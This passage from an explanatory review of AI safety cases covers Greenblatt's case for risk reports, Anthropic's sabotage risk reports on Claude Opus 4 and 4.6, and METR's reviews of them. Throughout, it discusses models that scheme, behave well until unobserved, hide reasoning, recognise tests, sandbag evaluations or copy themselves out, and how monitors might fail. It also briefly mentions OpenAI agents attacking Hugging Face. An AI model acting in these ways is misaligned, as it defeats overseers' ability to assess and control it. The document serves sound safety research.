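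Bloomfield proposes two documents to deal with this. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker makes a claim about their own understanding and supports it with evidence. He calls the work preliminary.

Barrett and colleagues tried out both documents on RobotCorp, with team members playing the safety expert and the decision-maker. The decision-maker has to understand the safety case, the system it describes, the decision and why the company is asking that question rather than another. For each, they must be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The tests for understanding the system include these:

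- **Explain:** Write a page on the system and its risks that a production-line worker can understand.
- **Predict:** Say how the risk would change in situations that an expert has kept secret until then, such as half the reviewers leaving. The decision-maker passes with at least five good answers out of six.
- **Challenge:** Find all the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

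The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They may not need to know how Gemini works internally if only its output matters. But the team member responsible for understanding the decision wrote that they did not understand the derivation of the 1 in 10,000 target at all, and that the decision depended on it. The target has no derivation, so an approval based on it would have been unsupported.

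While writing these statements, team members found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. But none of them took the tests, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. Some of the tests would also be easy to pass, because the decision-maker marks their own answers.

In a large company, the chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Bloomfield's scheme allows this if each person can give good reasons for trusting the next. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive without technical knowledge could show that the trust was justified. Even a manager who understood RobotCorp's case perfectly would know more exactly which of its doubts remained open, but that understanding would not resolve them.

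## 2025 to 2026: reporting evidence of risk instead of arguing for safety

Some AI safety researchers would rather see developers publish what they know about the dangers of their systems than argue that the systems are safe. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI that may be misaligned, argued that developers are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives soon. In September he added that trying to write one does harm, because it puts researchers in the position of defending the model.

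### Why strong safety cases may never exist

Greenblatt's first argument is about safety cases strict enough to keep the risk of existential catastrophe below about 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a case for AI that outperforms top human experts, assuming they build that AI within four years.

One obstacle is theft, since the company would have to protect the AI against the most determined operations of the most capable states. The other is scheming. Suppose all the evidence a company can gather about scheming is favorable, which Greenblatt thought about 15% likely. He might then put the probability that the AI is scheming at 3%. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, the company would need a further argument that cuts it by a factor of 12, for example that its safeguards would stop even a scheming AI. He saw a 40% chance that the company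 could not cut the risk tenfold without accepting safeguards so burdensome that it fell behind its rivals.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research. On an optimistic estimate, they would add about six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need their own safety cases.

These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and Greenblatt thought a case for a 5% risk more feasible. Part of his reasoning does not depend on the numbers. An AI may well have an 80% chance of being safe even though nobody can tell whether it belongs to the safe 80%. A safety case has to show that a particular AI is safe, with evidence that others can check, which is much harder than being right 80% of the time.

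He also doubted that a company would stop if it could not make a safety case, because the pause might have to last years, which would end its chances of competing. He thought a company more careful than its rivals often should not pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks the others create. If he is right, a test that matters only as part of a safety case has little value, since failing it would not stop the company. He preferred tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, which might persuade governments or other companies to act.

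All this concerns AI far more capable than M, the coding model. M's team might still produce a good safety case for using M inside one company for six months. But the team would also need to work out what happens if the case fails, which a safety case does not cover.

### What a risk report would contain

Greenblatt made his second argument in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He shares Leveson's worry about confirmation bias and expects the bias to be worse at AI companies, because they will want the document to make them look good and probably won't stop if the argument is weak.

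In place of a safety case, Greenblatt wants the company to publish a risk report covering:

- whether the company kept its commitments on catastrophic risk, and how well they worked
- incidents, such as misaligned behaviour, security failures and mistakes that could matter more later
- interviews with employees about current and future risks
- risks that the available evidence cannot rule out

The report should contain all the significant evidence that an outsider would need to estimate the risk, but it does not have to state how large the risk is. The company could black out trade secrets and dangerous information. Reviewers without financial ties to the company would check what it had removed, ask for more information and comment on the risk. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report.

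Greenblatt offers no experimental evidence that researchers think differently when they write a risk report, and he concedes that the pressure to play down concerns would remain. A reader replied on Redwood Research's blog that a new name is unlikely to make authors say more about extreme dangers. Haddon-Cave had also hoped that a new name, "risk case", would discourage people from assuming that an aircraft was safe. In both proposals, the new name seems to matter less than who writes the document and what they must include.

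### Risks that involve an adversary

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, questions the comparison with other industries. Engineers developed safety cases for machines such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, which are dangerous mainly because their many parts make them complex to manage. The AI risks that safety cases would address involve an adversary, either a person misusing the AI or the AI itself.

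A scheming M could behave well until nobody was checking, then choose the change that reviewers were least likely to question, whereas a worn valve is as likely to fail during an inspection as on any other day. A failure rate from ordinary tests would therefore be weak evidence of what M would do at its best opportunity. Shlegeris adds that engineers have tried to write similar cases for security, where adversaries are common, but that this work is still experimental. He doesn't think information security is a good model either, since it too is mostly about managing complicated systems.

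His point is a stronger objection to copying methods from aviation than to structured arguments. Balesni and colleagues' proposed control argument, for example, already takes an adversary into account. A risk report would have the same difficulty, because incident records leave out whatever a careful adversary has hidden.

### The burden of proof

The strongest objection to Greenblatt's proposal, which he raises himself, is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and a company that cannot show its AI is safe should not go ahead. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be scarce, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. In that situation, the same state of knowledge could be described as "the AI companies can't argue for safety", which sounds like a reason to pause, or as "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to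 continue.

In the sabotage tests, M failed 200 times to get a hidden flaw past the reviewers. But M might have been hiding its ability, so the team was only about 53% confident that it could not succeed. If the company must be 95% confident before using M, it has to wait. If it may use M unless someone finds strong evidence of danger, it can start at once, because nobody has seen M succeed.

The rule also affects which tests the company runs. Under the first rule, the company has a reason to run more tests, but also to pick ones M is likely to pass. Under the second, it has a reason to avoid week-long attempts, since they could only cause it trouble.

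Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs to developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones. He also expects that few people will demand drastic action because a company's argument was poor. The emphasis may also make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would still have developers announce when they can no longer make a compelling argument for safety, and would let them include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

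With these additions, his proposal is closer to the opposing view than its title suggests. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and choosing between a risk report and a safety case doesn't settle that. A company that publishes a risk report could still promise not to use M unless independent reviewers found the evidence good enough, and a company that writes a safety case could use M even after failing to support the case's top claim.

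Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a poor imitation of a safety case. They say that in safety engineering, the people who write a case should collect evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what he asks for. They see his objection as another form of the old complaint about "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They also read him as saying that safety cases are not useful, which is a stronger claim than he made.

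Collecting evidence earlier would help M's team. Developers might have noticed early versions of M giving up on tasks they could do, which would help show whether M failed the sabotage tests on purpose. But earlier records might be inconclusive, and the team would again need a rule for deciding under doubt. The reply also describes how people ought to write safety cases, whereas Greenblatt is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will write. The Nimrod team's safety case was a paper exercise, even though the team worked in an industry with long experience of aircraft safety.

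### Anthropic's pilot report

The first large test of the idea came in October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's autonomous, misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes catastrophes in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

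Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because its staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one. The argument begins with three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
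3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then went through nine pathways to catastrophe and rated how much each protection reduces the risk. The ratings for three of the pathways show why it did not rely on the general claims alone.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring and related safeguards |
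|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple actions | Strong | Weak |
| Leaking company secrets | A few simple actions | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and running independently | A few complex actions | Moderate | Strong |

The first two claims help most against complex plans, which give the model many chances to make a visible mistake, and least against leaks, because a model could leak documents in a single conversation. Anthropic ran Opus 4 ten times in each of 11 invented scenarios where the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing at an AI company, and the model leaked nothing. Even if the 110 runs were independent and typical of real use, the result would be compatible with a leak in up to 2.7% of such situations (1 − 0.05^(1/110), at 95% confidence). Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated pathway, though the furthest removed from direct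 catastrophe.

A writer trying only to defend the model would have had little reason to rank its weakest points this way. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4, if it somehow ended up running on an outside server, would very likely keep pursuing whatever goal its instructions there set. Still, developers can also be candid when they write safety cases, as DeepMind was when it listed many doubts about its own scheming case.

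### Whether the pilot is a safety case

The pilot's top claim appears in its introduction, where Anthropic says it will argue that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage. The three claims and nine pathways support this conclusion, much as subclaims would in GSN. Anthropic also calls the document "this safety case" in one footnote.

Anthropic tried to avoid claiming that its list of pathways was complete. It wrote that nobody deeply understands the full range of risks, and made the narrower claim that its evidence would largely deal with any severe pathway. But this claim also has to hold for pathways that nobody has listed. That is plausible for an unlisted pathway that needs a long, complicated plan, because the general claims would apply to it, but they would offer much less protection against one as simple as a leak. The conclusion therefore still depends on the completeness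 side-claim, though in a different form.

The protections also depend on one another. Anthropic described its safeguards and its findings about the model's abilities and goals as all "load-bearing", and warned that a major change in any of these could substantially increase the risk. For example, the simple monitoring is adequate only because Opus 4 is bad at hiding.

In one respect the pilot is better specified than many safety cases. Anthropic listed circumstances that would put its conclusion in doubt for a later model, including:

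- an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025
- a new method that cuts the model's failure rate on a sabotage test to less than half
- use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing

By these standards the report covered Opus 4.1, a close successor, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released. Its conclusion therefore no longer applied to Anthropic's newest models.

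### METR's first review

Anthropic asked for two reviews of the pilot, one from an internal team and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low. METR also accepted the step from the nine pathways to the overall conclusion, and raised no issue about whether the list of pathways was complete. An early version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with the report. After Anthropic revised the report, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

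Two of the significant issues concerned concealment. METR thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing down a plan to do so, because hiding could be intuitive or a habit learned in training. It might likewise recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, in which case its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence about its goals. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR suggested that models of the time might already be able to do these things if there were no precautions against them.

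The review's most useful result was a correction to Anthropic's report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. A model trained that way might learn to stop mentioning bad intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. By asking about the evidence, METR found what eliminative argumentation calls an undermining defeater, which it could not have found by rereading the published argument.

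METR depended on Anthropic for most of this information. It interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers and could not verify the estimates of computing power. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer set out to deceive it.

### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and its argument now used four general claims and covered eight pathways. The eight pathways do not include leaks, which were the weakest point of the pilot.

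METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's conclusion but finds more problems with its reasoning than with the pilot's. METR's first main objection was that Anthropic relied on artificial tests of the model's goals without examining in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests. The second was that Anthropic's assessment missed minor misbehaviour that METR and others had seen, so there might be more that nobody had noticed. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

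The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of employees. Anthropic also made few testable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to try. It later told METR, a reviewer, privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

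METR wrote a second review after Anthropic revised the report in March, but METR (2026) recommends the first, which covers the original version. METR also says that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the model lacks dramatic new abilities, but poor evidence about a model that waits for a good opportunity. Relying on it there resembles believing that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for years. Anthropic also did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model, so a safety case written for that decision could not have used it.

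### A conclusion accepted and an argument rejected

Anthropic revised its safety policy later in February 2026 and now publishes regular Risk Reports under it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the pilot, thinks it helps that a report cannot block a release by itself, because this makes it easier to be candid. The same revision dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Authors may therefore report bad news more freely, but a poor report also has fewer consequences.

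METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the first Risk Report about the danger that AI takes over research, including research on AI, and speeds it up enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

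METR found the survey far too weak for the purpose. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace such a researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while putting the chance at 40%, so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a large risk.

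Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but following up only the worrying answers can correct errors in only one direction. The survey's title referred to the capability level it was meant to rule in or out, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". Greenblatt feared this framing in safety cases, and it also appeared in the evidence for a risk report.

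METR also objected to the logic, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI might speed up research dangerously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also pointed out that Anthropic gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field.

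A reviewer could not have approved a safety case on these grounds, because the argument failed to support its top claim. METR could give a more informative answer because it judged the quality of Anthropic's argument separately from the size of the risk. But a manager or politician who reads only that METR "agrees" would miss that Anthropic had not shown what it claimed. METR supplied the missing evidence, so the burden of proof had in effect moved to METR.

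METR's independence also had limits. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic black out sensitive details in the review, and for this pilot Anthropic could also veto publication. It did neither, and METR wants to remove the veto in future.

These documents have most of the features of a safety case: a top claim, supporting claims, evidence and conditions for expiry. They lack a stated threshold and a rule that the company must stop if the argument fails. They also fall short of Greenblatt's proposal, since the company writes them itself and starts from a favourable conclusion. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, which were one of the main things Greenblatt wanted such a report to contain. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) is closer to his proposal in that METR wrote it, after assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind,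 Meta and OpenAI used internally. It judged whole companies instead of single models.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases while Anthropic has been publishing risk reports. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models and checked its safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

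In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. Developers would have to make the argument much earlier than in a report on a released model, which partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin too late. The requirement would also give the burden of proof a practical effect, because a stopped run could not resume until someone made the case.

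Such a case would be hard to write. Suppose M's company wants to continue training M's successor. The team can test the current model, but the run is meant to make it more capable, so an inability argument could stop being true during the run. The team would do better to argue that the training environment could contain a much more capable model, and to ask for approval of a short stretch of training at a time, with new tests before each extension. METR used months of uneventful public use as evidence for Opus 4.6, but the team could not do the same because the public would not yet have the model.

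Greenblatt's objection also applies to this proposal. If the company writes the case, judges it and pays for every day of delay, it has strong reasons to accept a weak argument. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer will stop some training for two weeks over safety. Greenblatt had expected companies to accept short delays but doubted they would accept long ones. A stronger test would be whether a company keeps a run stopped for many months because of a gap in its safety case.
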